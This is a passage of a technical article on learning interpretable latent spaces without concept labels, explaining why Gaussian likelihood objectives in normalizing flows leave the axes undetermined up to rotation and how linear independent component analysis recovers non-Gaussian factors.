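# Learning interpretable latent spaces without concept labels: what independence objectives guarantee

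## Latent codes, concept labels and what counts as recovering a factor

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, which it transforms from layer to layer. The list at a chosen layer is the input's latent code, and the space of all such codes is the network's latent space at that layer. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from the code alone, so the code has to hold nearly everything about the image. People who want to understand or edit what a network does would like to read its codes number by number, with an object's position in one place and its colour in another, but they usually can't. Learning an interpretable latent space means finding a transformation of the codes that makes this possible. One branch of research attempts this without telling the network what any number should mean. It relies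 on statistical properties of the codes, and above all tries to make the new coordinates independent of one another.

### Why single coordinates are hard to read

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a convenient case in which each neuron in an image classifier fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some real neurons behave this way, but many others are "polysemantic", responding to unrelated mixtures of features, and single-feature neurons seem to be rare in large language models. In such distributed codes, a property of the input corresponds to a pattern across many coordinates, and each coordinate takes part in many patterns. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, consider distributed coding crucial to a network's robustness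 against noisy inputs, which is a reason not to expect it to disappear by itself.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes to illustrate several ways a code can be distributed. A compositional code is easy to read because the network could have one neuron for "green" and one for "square", and represent a green square by firing both. In superposition, the network packs more features than it has neurons into overlapping patterns. A network could also hold a readable code in rotated form, with the features lying along directions other than the coordinate axes.

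Rotating a code matters to anyone who wants to read its individual coordinates, although Olah treats rotation as trivial because it leaves the code's geometry unchanged. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a network may have exactly as many features as dimensions and still have no readable coordinate. Elhage and colleagues explain why this can happen. Multiplying the code by any invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹ gives an identical model with different coordinates, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates. The axes do matter in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, but even there features often fail to line up with them.

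### What concept labels cost and what they miss

The direct remedy is to specify what the coordinates should mean using concept labels, which mark the human concepts present in an input. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from an image, then predicts its final answer from those concepts alone. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), each image has a vector with one entry per concept, marked present, absent or not annotated. Annotating 10,000 images in full for 100 concepts would take a million judgements, so the paper uses annotations for only a subset of images for each concept. According to *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023), labelling is generally slow and expensive, and only a small percentage of today's data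 sets have labels. Esser and colleagues tried to reduce the work to two sketches per concept, such as one of round curves and one of angular ones, from which a style-transfer program generates the training images.

Labels also contain mistakes. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment that flipped each training label at random with a fixed probability. A main advantage of bottleneck models is that a person can improve the answer by correcting a predicted concept by hand. The noise significantly reduced this benefit in models trained with the usual loss, but reduced it less in models trained with a different loss.

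Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) note in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that even accurate labels usually come from stored collections and may not suit the person who needs the explanation. For example, "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but gibberish to a patient. Labels also fail to keep unwanted information out. In one of their examples, a network learns from fully labelled images to extract the shape and size of a small white figure, but these two outputs also carry information about its position, so a second program can use them to guess, better than chance, which corner the figure is closer to.

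Annotators can also label only what they have words for. Elhage and colleagues observe that if the protein-folding system AlphaFold has found some chemical structure that matters for folding, people may not understand it at first. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, likewise expect that interpreting networks may require new words. Learning without labels is attractive because it is cheap and could find structure that no annotator would have listed, but it is difficult to know what that structure represents.

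### From factors to data

To judge whether a method has found the right underlying quantities, researchers need a model of how the data were generated. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the common two-step model. First, a random draw sets the values of a few underlying quantities, called factors. The factors then produce the observation.

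Take a collection of images, each showing one disc on a grey background. Let s₁ be the disc's horizontal position and s₂ its colour on a scale from red to blue, both measured so that their average is zero and their variance is one. Some unknown process f renders the image:

x = f(s), with s = (s₁, s₂).

The function f is the mixing map. Nearly any pixel's value depends on both factors, hence the name. The usual theory assumes that f is invertible, so that different factor values always give different images, and that the factors are independent, which means that their joint density is a product:

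p(s) = p₁(s₁) · p₂(s₂).

If position and colour are independent, knowing that a disc is on the left doesn't change the probability that it is red. *Representation Learning* (2012) motivates independence by assuming that different explanatory factors tend to change independently of each other in real data. This assumption can fail, as it does for a traffic light, where each position always has the same colour.

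A method without labels receives only x. It learns a map g and returns z = g(x), whose coordinates z₁ and z₂ are the components. Its success depends on the overall map from s to z, which applies f and then g. If z₁ is position and z₂ is colour, the method has recovered the factors. The same set-up applies to a trained network's latent codes instead of pixels. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the codes as the observed data, and f then covers both the rendering of the image and the network's encoding of it.

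### Identifiability and the ladder of ambiguities

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two parameter settings that produce the same distribution of observations must be equal:

P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

Their example is a coin with probability θ of landing heads. Enough tosses reveal θ, so the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" when the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same distribution of results as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Neither more data nor a better algorithm can tell the two apart.

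Models with hidden factors rarely pass this strict test, so theorems state identifiability "up to" some remaining ambiguity. In the words of Joshi and colleagues, it characterises "an equivalence class of explanations", not a unique truth. How much a theorem is worth to someone who wants to read components depends on the size of that class. For the disc:

| Remaining ambiguity | What a perfectly fitted model might return | How to get position back |
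|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary mixing | z₁ = s₁ + s₂², z₂ = s₂ + z₁² | z₁ − (z₂ − z₁²)² |
| Linear map | z₁ = 2s₁ + s₂, z₂ = s₁ + s₂ | z₁ − z₂ |
| Rotation | z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, z₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2 | (z₁ − z₂)/√2 |
| Signed permutation | z₁ = −s₂, z₂ = s₁ | z₂ |
| Relabelling with separate rescaling | z₁ = s₂³, z₂ = exp(s₁) | log z₂ |

No information is missing in any of these cases, but under arbitrary mixing nobody could find the formula in the right-hand column without already knowing the factors. Some ordinary networks recover the factors up to a linear map, which is a much milder ambiguity. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that if the class labels depend on the factors in a particular log-linear way, and the code has enough dimensions, then the best possible classifier's code is a linear mixture of the factors, apart from parts that don't affect its output. A single neuron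 in such a network will almost certainly respond to a mixture of factors. In their synthetic experiments, with ten random seeds per set-up, every set-up at full capacity recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear map, but individual neurons represented single factors only when the factors were sparse and the neurons' activations could not be negative.

A signed permutation does no harm. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* that the data cannot determine whether a component should measure position from left to right or from right to left. A user can see which direction it uses by looking.

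Relabelling with separate rescaling does not quite fit the sequence, because it includes the signed permutations and excludes most rotations but also allows curved rescalings that no linear map can produce. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes it, in slightly different symbols, as z_j = ψ_j(s_π(j)), where π is a reordering and each ψ_j is an invertible function of one variable. Each component changes with only one factor, so the representation is disentangled. Independence alone cannot guarantee more than this. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, then so are exp(s₁) and s₂³, and an objective that rewards only independence cannot choose between the two pairs. The same paper gives a weaker, block-level version. If the disc could also move up and down, a block-level guarantee might return the two position coordinates mixed together but free of colour.

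Squires and Ravikumar give a theorem that limits the ambiguity using two sets of transformations. The first contains every transformation of the factors that keeps their distribution within the assumed family, for example by leaving them independent. The second contains every transformation that the assumed family of mixing maps can absorb. Under suitable technical conditions, only transformations in both sets can remain as ambiguities. Assuming a linear mixing map restricts the second set to invertible linear maps. Also requiring independent factors with unit variance restricts the overlap to rotations and reflections, and narrowing the overlap further requires another assumption.

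### Four claims that are easy to run together

The phrase "interpretable independent components" could mean that the components are independent, that retraining gives the same components, that the components match the factors that generated the data, or that a person finds them meaningful. Nelson and colleagues call the second property statistical identifiability and the third structural identifiability. A model is statistically identifiable if, for any two perfectly trained copies, some allowed transformation (such as a rotation) brings one copy's codes to within a small error of the other's. It is structurally identifiable if such a transformation brings the codes to within a small error of the true factors.

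They also compared two separately trained copies of the image classifier ResNet-18. The best reordering of coordinates left an average error of 0.382 times the latent space's diameter, while the best rigid transformation, essentially a rotation, left 0.206. The two codes therefore match much more closely in shape than in their individual coordinates.

The disc example is enough to distinguish the four claims. Suppose position and colour are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. After the 45-degree rotation from the table, the covariance of the two components is (Var s₂ − Var s₁)/2, which is zero, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. One training run could therefore return position and colour while another returns the two blends, even though both achieve perfect independence.

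Now suppose that the latent code consists of those two blends from the start, and that the training rule, among equally independent solutions, favours the one that changes the code least. Every run will return the code untouched. The components are independent and exactly reproducible, and each still mixes position with colour. (The implication does hold in the other direction: if every run matches the factors up to reordering and sign, the runs match each other.)

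A component can match a factor and still make no sense to a person. If the range of a disc's positions is cut into a thousand strips and shuffled, a component that encodes the shuffled position depends on position alone and loses no information, but its value jumps about as a person slides the disc to the right. Marconato and colleagues therefore require, in addition to disentanglement, that a component on average rise or fall steadily with its factor. Even such a component is no use to a person who lacks the concept. A colour-blind viewer, for example, cannot tell apart some wavelengths that shaped the image. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people could name, and "redness", which everyone understands, is not one of those causes. Human concepts also often depend on one another, as the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) notes, and strictly independent components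 cannot correspond one-to-one with dependent concepts.

A convincing name for a component is weak evidence that it recovers a factor. Joshi and colleagues stress that interpretable features need be neither unique nor identifiable, and that automatic scores for feature descriptions can be high even on random structure. Scores that measure how well components match the factors can also mislead, and they require data with known factors. The mean correlation coefficient, a common score of this kind, measures how strongly each component correlates with its best-fitting factor. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports false positives as high as 0.97 when the factors are correlated. For example, if most red discs sit on the left, a component that encodes only position will also correlate with colour.

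### What "without labels" covers

A method that trains without concept labels may still depend on labels in other ways. The codes may come from a classifier trained on class labels, and a user may need a few annotated examples afterwards to name the components. Researchers may also use labels to choose which trained model to keep. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without access to the true factors.

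Unlabelled data can also differ in what it reveals about the factors. Two video frames in which the disc moves but keeps its colour have no labels, yet they show that one thing changed while another stayed the same. *Representation Learning* notes that only a few factors tend to change from one real-world input to the next. A shuffled set of single images lacks this information. It provides only the marginal distribution, which is how often each kind of image or code occurs. Locatello and colleagues prove that this distribution cannot identify the true factors without further assumptions about the model and the data. The label-free objective of Esser and colleagues relies on this same distribution, fitting a Gaussian likelihood to the codes of single images and leaving users to interpret the components after training.

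## Fitting a Gaussian likelihood to latent codes

To build their invertible interpretation network, Esser and colleagues start from a trained network. They split it at a hidden layer into an early part E and a late part G, and freeze both. An image x then has the latent code z = E(x), and the original network's output is G(z). They add a second network, T, which takes only z as input and outputs a new code u = T(z) with the same number of coordinates. The coordinates of u are the components that a user later tries to interpret.

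In the supervised version, pairs of images that share a concept determine what each group of components represents. The unsupervised version uses no pairs and trains T so that u follows a standard normal distribution over the whole dataset, meaning each component has mean zero and variance one and is independent of the others.

T is a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose effect on probability density can be computed exactly. Because T is invertible, a user can change one component of T's output, apply T⁻¹ and pass the result to G to see how G's output changes. Inserting T followed by T⁻¹ between E and G does not change the original network's outputs.

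### The layers of the flow

Training T requires computing the determinant of its Jacobian for every example, which takes on the order of N³ operations for a general map with N inputs. Designers of flows therefore use layers that are easy to invert and whose Jacobian determinants are quick to compute. Esser and colleagues stack blocks of three such layers.

A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, h₁ and h₂, and changes each half using the other:

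h₁′ = h₁ · s₁(h₂) + t₁(h₂)

h₂′ = h₂ · s₂(h₁′) + t₂(h₁′)

The multiplication is coordinate by coordinate, and s₁, t₁, s₂ and t₂ are small ordinary networks. They need not be invertible, because given h₁′ and h₂′ we can compute s₂(h₁′) and t₂(h₁′), solve the second line for h₂, and then solve the first line for h₁. This only requires the scale factors to be nonzero. In Esser and colleagues' released code, each scale factor is the exponential of a number between −1 and 1, so a single step scales a coordinate by a factor between 0.37 and 2.72. Each line has a triangular Jacobian, and the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors.

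A normalisation layer, ActNorm, shifts and rescales each coordinate separately. Its initial shifts and scales give every coordinate mean zero and variance one on the first batch of data, and training then adjusts them. A shuffling layer then reorders the coordinates so that the next block splits them into different halves. The order is chosen at random before training and stays fixed. Reordering preserves volume, so it adds nothing to the log-determinant. T has twelve blocks for codes with 64 or 256 coordinates, and six for the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50 classifier.

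### Deriving the loss

Where T stretches space, it spreads probability more thinly, and the determinant of its Jacobian T′ measures by how much. If u has the standard normal density φ, the density that T assigns to a code z is therefore

p_T(z) = φ(T(z)) · |det T′(z)|.

Maximum likelihood training looks for the T that gives the observed codes the highest density, or equivalently the lowest average negative logarithm. The logarithm of φ contributes half the squared length of T(z) and a constant, (N/2) log 2π. Leaving out the constant, the loss is

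L(T) = E[ ½‖T(z)‖² − log |det T′(z)| ],

where E[…] is the mean over the dataset. The two terms pull in opposite directions. T could make the squared length tiny by squeezing all codes towards the origin, but the determinant would then shrink and the second term would grow. For a single coordinate with standard deviation σ that T multiplies by a, the loss is ½a²σ² − log a, and its minimum is at a = 1/σ, which gives the component a variance of one.

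Equation 12 of the paper has an incorrect minus sign in front of the squared length and omits the factor of ½, in both the preprint and the conference version. Doubling T lowers both terms, so the printed formula has no minimum and training would push the codes outwards indefinitely. Correcting only the sign would leave each component with a variance of ½, making samples from a standard normal too spread out by a factor of √2. The error seems to affect only the printed formula, since the released code computes half the sum of squares minus the log-determinant. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) gives a closely related flow loss with the correct sign and the factor of ½.

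### What the loss measures

Even a perfect T can't reduce the loss below a certain floor, because the codes themselves are spread out. With the constant restored, this floor is the entropy of the codes, which is fixed while E is frozen. The excess over the floor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true density of the codes from p_T. The divergence of one density from another is the average logarithm of their ratio, and it is zero only if they agree. Applying the same invertible map to both densities doesn't change the divergence, so the excess also equals the divergence of u's actual density q from the standard normal. *Whitening Convergence Rate of Coupling-based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Schnörr and Köthe, 2022) writes the loss in this form.

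Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo (2011), in *Iterative Gaussianization*, split the same divergence in two. Let qᵢ be the density of the component uᵢ taken alone. Dividing and multiplying by the product of these densities inside the logarithm gives

log [q(u) / φ(u)] = log [q(u) / ∏qᵢ(uᵢ)] + Σ log [qᵢ(uᵢ) / φᵢ(uᵢ)],

with φᵢ the one-dimensional standard normal density. Averaging both sides turns each logarithm into a divergence:

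excess loss = total correlation of u + Σ (divergence of uᵢ from a standard normal).

Neither part can be negative. The excess is therefore zero only if the components are independent and each one is also a standard normal.

The loss thus penalises more than dependence. Suppose a component records the disc's horizontal position perfectly, and the positions are spread evenly between the left and right edges. Even if this component is independent of everything else, its flat distribution (rescaled to variance one) adds about 0.18 nats to the loss, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. T can remove this penalty by stretching the two ends of the scale until the distribution is bell-shaped. This rescales the component separately from the others, which keeps the representation disentangled. The problem is that T's target is a standard normal, which in several dimensions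 is symmetric under every rotation.

### What a perfect fit guarantees, and when

If the excess reaches zero, the components are independent Gaussians. Drawing u from a standard normal and applying T⁻¹ then generates new codes. A user can also combine one component from one image with the rest from another and get a plausible code, since independent components occur in all combinations. This is close to the reason Esser and colleagues give for wanting independence, which is to let a user modify each part of the code separately. The architecture, by contrast, guarantees lossless inversion even before training.

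Reaching zero excess requires a flexible enough flow. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* that stacking enough coupling blocks of the kind described above brings the fitted distribution arbitrarily close to any bounded, continuous density with unlimited support and finite moments. They only conjecture that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which training minimises, also goes to zero. The variable scale factors matter because a flow whose Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere cannot fit every density, however large the flow is. For example, if such a flow is smooth, its fitted density has one peak, like the standard normal, so it cannot match the distribution of codes that form two separate clusters.

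Training also requires plenty of data, because the loss averages only over the training codes. A very flexible flow could place a narrow peak of density on each training code, which would lower the training loss but fit new codes poorly. Laparra and colleagues observe that their Gaussianization method needs early stopping to generalise well.

A best fit also requires the codes to have a density in the latent space. If they lie exactly on a line, or on any surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, they have no density there, and T can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by stretching the empty direction. For example, two coordinates with unit variances and a correlation of 0.999 produce codes that lie close to a line. The lowest possible loss, including the constant, is then about −0.27 nats, and it falls without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

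The released code avoids this by using a variational autoencoder. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and the latent code is drawn from the corresponding normal distribution. This noise makes the latent codes fill the whole space, but T then has to model the noise along with the information about the image, and no term in the loss separates the two. The released code adds no noise for classifiers, although the experiments on classifiers use the version with image pairs. Noise remains common in later work. *SimFlow* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier flows that add it to images or latent codes as data augmentation. *SimFlow* instead fixes the encoder's variance at a constant such as 0.5 and trains the encoder and flow together.

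### Three solutions with the same loss

Even if all of these conditions hold and training reaches the optimum, much remains open, as a small example with only linear maps shows. Let a frozen encoder produce codes with two jointly normal coordinates, z₁ and z₂, each with mean zero and variance one, and with correlation 0.6. If T leaves the code unchanged, the loss including the constant is 2.838 nats. Both coordinates are already standard normal, so the loss exceeds its floor only by the total correlation, which for two normal variables is −½ log(1 − 0.6²) = 0.223 nats. The floor is therefore 2.615 nats.

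To reach it, T must produce two uncorrelated components with unit variance, a transformation called whitening. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that a matrix W whitens data with covariance Σ whenever WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition. They compare five common choices, which reduce to three here because the variances equal one. Principal-axis whitening rotates the code onto its directions of greatest and least variance and then rescales it. Symmetric whitening uses the one symmetric matrix that satisfies the condition. Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix, so one new component depends on only one old coordinate.

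In the last column of the table, we assume that the codes come from the discs in the earlier example, where position s₁ and colour s₂ are independent standard normal variables.

| Whitening | u₁ | u₂ | The code (1, 1) becomes | u₁ is position and u₂ is colour if the encoder computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-axis | 0.559z₁ + 0.559z₂ | −1.118z₁ + 1.118z₂ | (1.118, 0) | z₁ = 0.894s₁ − 0.447s₂, z₂ = 0.894s₁ + 0.447s₂ |
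| Symmetric | 1.186z₁ − 0.395z₂ | −0.395z₁ + 1.186z₂ | (0.791, 0.791) | z₁ = 0.949s₁ + 0.316s₂, z₂ = 0.316s₁ + 0.949s₂ |
| Cholesky | 1.25z₁ − 0.75z₂ | z₂ | (0.5, 1) | z₁ = 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂, z₂ = s₂ |

All three matrices have determinant 1.25, and half the squared length averages 1 under each, so the mean loss is 1 − log 1.25 + log 2π = 2.615 nats for all three. The likelihoods also match for individual codes. For example, the three maps send the code (1, 1) to different points, but each point's squared distance from the origin is 1.25, so all three assign the code exactly the same likelihood.

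The last column shows why more data would not help. Its three encoders mix position and colour differently, but all produce normal codes with unit variances and correlation 0.6, so no one can tell from the codes alone which encoder made them. If the third encoder made them, Cholesky whitening returns position and colour, while the other two methods return blends that are just as independent.

The same holds for any flow. Let Q be a rotation, and compare T with the network that applies T and then Q. Rotation preserves lengths, so ‖QT(z)‖ = ‖T(z)‖, and since |det Q| = 1 the log-determinant does not change either. The two networks have equal loss on every single code, at every stage of training and not only at the optimum. (A much larger family of curved maps also leaves the standard normal, and with it the loss, unchanged.)

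Kessy and colleagues choose a unique whitening by adding a criterion. Symmetric whitening minimises the average squared distance between old and new codes. In the example, this distance is 0.21, compared with 0.40 for Cholesky whitening and 1.32 for principal-axis whitening. Principal-axis whitening puts as much of the original variation as possible into the first component, here 80 per cent. Either criterion makes the result reproducible, but neither involves the factors, so the components may still be mixtures of factors.

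### What picks the axes in practice

Training stops at some T even though the loss cannot determine the orientation. The orientation must therefore come from the architecture, the random numbers drawn at the start of training, or both.

In the two-coordinate example, one coupling layer is enough to whiten the codes. With s₁ = 1.25, t₁(h₂) = −0.75h₂, s₂ = 1 and t₂ = 0, the layer is exactly Cholesky whitening, and u₂ equals z₂. If a shuffling layer had first swapped the two coordinates, the same settings would have kept z₁ and changed z₂. The axes the user gets would then depend on a random reordering drawn before the program processes any data.

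Draxler and colleagues analyse flows that place a fixed random rotation before each coupling layer, where the possible outcomes form a continuum. They prove that coupling flows of every common type can whiten data, and that each added block shrinks the error by at least a constant factor on average. A single block would be enough if the rotation aligned the data with its principal axes, but they note that a random rotation has zero probability of doing so. Their formulas imply that, with only two coordinates, one block whitens the code from any starting rotation. One of the two final components is then the direction that the random rotation placed in the half the coupling layer leaves unchanged, rescaled to unit variance.

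There is no comparable formula for twelve blocks trained together. A deep flow can represent many orientations. Draxler and colleagues cite a proof that 48 linear coupling blocks can produce any invertible linear map with positive determinant, which includes every rotation. A shallower flow may fit some orientations slightly better than others, because its small networks can represent some transformations more easily than others. The likelihood would then favour those orientations, though there is no obvious reason why they should align with position or colour. Esser and colleagues ran three trials for each dataset and measured image quality, but similar image quality does not show whether the axes agreed.

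A method that predates these flows makes the freedom explicit. Laparra and colleagues turn data into a standard normal by repeating two steps. They first reshape each coordinate separately until it is normal, which removes the one-dimensional part of the divergence and leaves the total correlation unchanged. They then rotate the data, which keeps the overall divergence constant but converts some of the total correlation into non-normality of single coordinates. The next round of reshaping removes that non-normality.

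They tested random rotations, rotations onto the principal axes, and rotations from linear independent component analysis, which searches for the most independent directions. The data were 10,000 points drawn uniformly from a rotated cube in 2 to 16 dimensions. All three led to a normal distribution. In 16 dimensions, this took an average of 139 rounds with random rotations, 73 with principal axes and 22 with independent component analysis. Independent component analysis was nevertheless the slowest, taking over an hour, while the other two took less than a second.

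The cube's independent directions are its edges. Random rotations ignore them, but the procedure still ends in an equally good Gaussian. Laparra and colleagues accept this because they only want to estimate densities, and they remark that the "qualitative meaning" of a region in the final space differs with the rotations used. The principal-axis version also stops making progress if the coordinates are all normal and uncorrelated but not jointly normal. The three whitenings above reach full independence only because the codes in that example are jointly normal.

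### What the image experiments test

Esser and colleagues evaluate the unsupervised version by generating images with it. They draw u from a standard normal, apply T⁻¹, and decode the result with the autoencoder. They score the images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of a pretrained classifier's activations on real and generated images. Lower scores are better. They take the competing methods' scores from an earlier comparison. One of these methods, TwoStageVAE, trains a second variational autoencoder on the codes of the first. The other four are generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

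| Dataset | Invertible network | TwoStageVAE | WGAN GP | WGAN | DRAGAN | BEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 16.0 | 29.3 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 27.7 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects, animals) | 45.7 | 72.9 | 55.8 | 55.2 | 69.8 | 71.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 20.2 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 38.9 |

The lead on MNIST is within the spread between trials, but the leads on the other three datasets are large. The supplement also has a more direct test of T. Images decoded from random draws look more coherent when the draws first pass through T⁻¹ than when they are made directly in the autoencoder's latent space. Together these results are decent evidence that T fits the density of the codes well.

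The FID scores are not evidence about T's axes. Suppose someone replaces T with QT, where Q is a rotation. Generating an image now means drawing u from a standard normal, rotating it back and applying T⁻¹. A rotated standard normal is still a standard normal, so the generated images have the same distribution and the same expected FID as before. The expected FID would therefore be the same whether T's components are position and colour or two blends of them.

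FID also depends heavily on the autoencoder. When Esser and colleagues released their code, they reported new scores of 5.3, 9.7, 38.7 and 19.8 on the four datasets, in the order of the table. They credit the improvement to spectral normalisation in the discriminator, which is used to train the autoencoder and is not part of T's loss. Recent work on larger flows shows the same dependence. In *One Layer Is Enough* (2025), one flow architecture scores 4.51 on ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels when it models the codes of a standard autoencoder, and 2.67 with codes adapted from a pretrained vision model. That architecture comes from *STARFlow* (2025), which reports a score of 2.40 and describes it as close to the limit set by the decoder. Zhao and colleagues have since reached 2.15, and none of these gains required knowing what any component represents.

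The interpolations have the same limitation. Esser and colleagues take the codes of two images and decode points along the straight line between them. Lines in the autoencoder's original space produce ghosting, with both images faintly visible, whereas lines in the space of u produce clean intermediate images. But a rotation maps straight lines to straight lines, so although QT would send the two endpoints to new places, mapping the line between them back would give the same sequence of images.

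A clean midpoint depends partly on how smoothly T⁻¹ and the decoder behave where training codes are sparse, so interpolation isn't a pure test of density either. A random draw of 64 independent standard normal components typically lies about 8 units from the origin, but the midpoint between two such draws is typically only about 5.7 units away, where there are few training codes.

### Whether users can attribute meaning afterwards

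Esser and colleagues conclude from the independence of the components that the method "allows users to attribute meaning to this representation after training". If this means that each component has a meaning for the user to discover, the conclusion is wrong because of the rotation argument. Suppose a user varies u₁ and watches the decoded discs. With one T the disc moves to the right, but with a rotated and equally good T it also turns bluer as it moves. In both cases every intermediate image looks natural and u₁ is independent of u₂. The user may still call the rotated u₁ "position", especially after looking at only a few examples, and no statistic of the fitted distribution would reveal the mistake.

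The latent space is still interpretable in a weaker sense. Given a few images with an attribute and a few without it, a user can average the codes of each group and take the difference as a direction for that attribute. Esser and colleagues demonstrate this on faces, moving codes along directions for beards and smiles. The direction gets its meaning from the examples and generally will not line up with any axis. If T is rotated, the direction rotates with it and the edited image stays the same. T still helps, since moving in a straight line in its space tends to produce natural images, but independence does not single out the axes.

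Esser and colleagues raise this objection themselves when they introduce the supervised version. They write that without additional constraints the semantics of a factor are "unspecified", and they use image pairs to specify them. In a follow-up the same year, Rombach and colleagues state that without supervision one "cannot reliably discover" meaningful explanatory factors in an autoencoder's code, and they again train the interpreting network on image pairs.

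## What linear independent component analysis recovers

The three whitenings of the disc codes tied because the disc's position and colour were both Gaussian. If the factors have almost any other distribution and the encoder is linear, the codes contain enough information to identify the right whitening, and linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses that information. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible.

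The model is

x = As,

where s contains n independent factors, A is an unknown invertible n-by-n matrix, and x is the observed vector, which may be a set of sensor readings or a network's latent code. Suppose someone explains the same data differently, as x = Bz, where the components of z are also independent. Comon's theorem states that if at most one of the factors is Gaussian, then B = AΛP, where P reorders the components and Λ multiplies each by a nonzero constant. The rival explanation therefore contains the original factors, up to order, sign and scale. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Darmois and Skitovich had already proved the underlying mathematics in the 1950s.

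Observing x cannot resolve the remaining ambiguity, since doubling a factor and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged. By convention, each factor has a variance of one, which removes the ambiguity of scale and leaves only the signed permutations.

### From whitening to non-Gaussian directions

Most ICA algorithms begin by whitening. If W whitens the data x = As, then Wx = Rs, where R = WA. Both s and Rs have uncorrelated components with unit variance, so RRᵀ = I, which makes R a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For a code with 64 coordinates, A has 4,096 unknown entries and the covariance matrix has 2,080 distinct numbers, which leaves 2,016 unknowns, the angles of the rotation. Principal component analysis stops at this point because it uses only covariances.

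ICA finds the angles by looking for directions in which the whitened data are far from Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues justify this with the central limit theorem, which loosely implies that a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. A direction that blends two factors should therefore look more Gaussian than a direction that contains only one.

A simple measure is the excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one, it is

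κ(y) = E[y⁴] − 3.

It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for flat distributions and positive for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails. Now let y = cos θ · s₁ + sin θ · s₂ be the projection of two independent factors onto a direction at angle θ. When we expand y⁴ and take the mean, every term with an odd power of a factor vanishes, and the result simplifies to

κ(y) = cos⁴θ · κ(s₁) + sin⁴θ · κ(s₂).

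The two weights add up to one when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees and to less than one at every other angle. A factor spread uniformly between −√3 and √3 has variance one and E[y⁴] = 1.8, so its excess kurtosis is −1.2.

| Angle θ | Two uniform factors | s₁ uniform, s₂ Gaussian | Two Gaussian factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 15° | −1.05 | −1.04 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | −0.68 | 0 |
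| 45° | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 90° | −1.20 | 0 | 0 |

With two uniform factors, an equal mix at 45 degrees has half the excess kurtosis of either factor, and a search for the largest absolute value ends at 0 or 90 degrees. With one uniform and one Gaussian factor, the search finds the uniform factor, and the Gaussian one must lie at right angles to it. With two Gaussian factors, the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle, so the search cannot identify the factors.

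The disc codes show the same effect. Suppose the encoder computes z₁ = 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂ and z₂ = s₂, as in one row of the earlier whitening table, but position and colour are now uniform. The Gaussian loss is still 2.615 nats for all three whitenings, because for linear maps it depends only on the covariance. The codes also contain information that the Gaussian loss does not use, such as their excess kurtosis. This is −0.82 for both components after principal-axis whitening, −0.98 after symmetric whitening and −1.20 after Cholesky whitening, which recovers position and colour. Starting from the symmetric solution, ICA would rotate the axes by 18.4 degrees and recover them too.

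### Why one Gaussian factor is harmless

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that explains the odd-looking condition of "at most one". Suppose that s has independent components and that u = Rs, for some rotation R, has independent components too. The logarithm of u's density is then a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. Expressed through the factors, this means that

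R D(s) Rᵀ

must be a diagonal matrix at every point s, where D(s) is the diagonal matrix whose entries are the second derivatives of the factors' log-densities.

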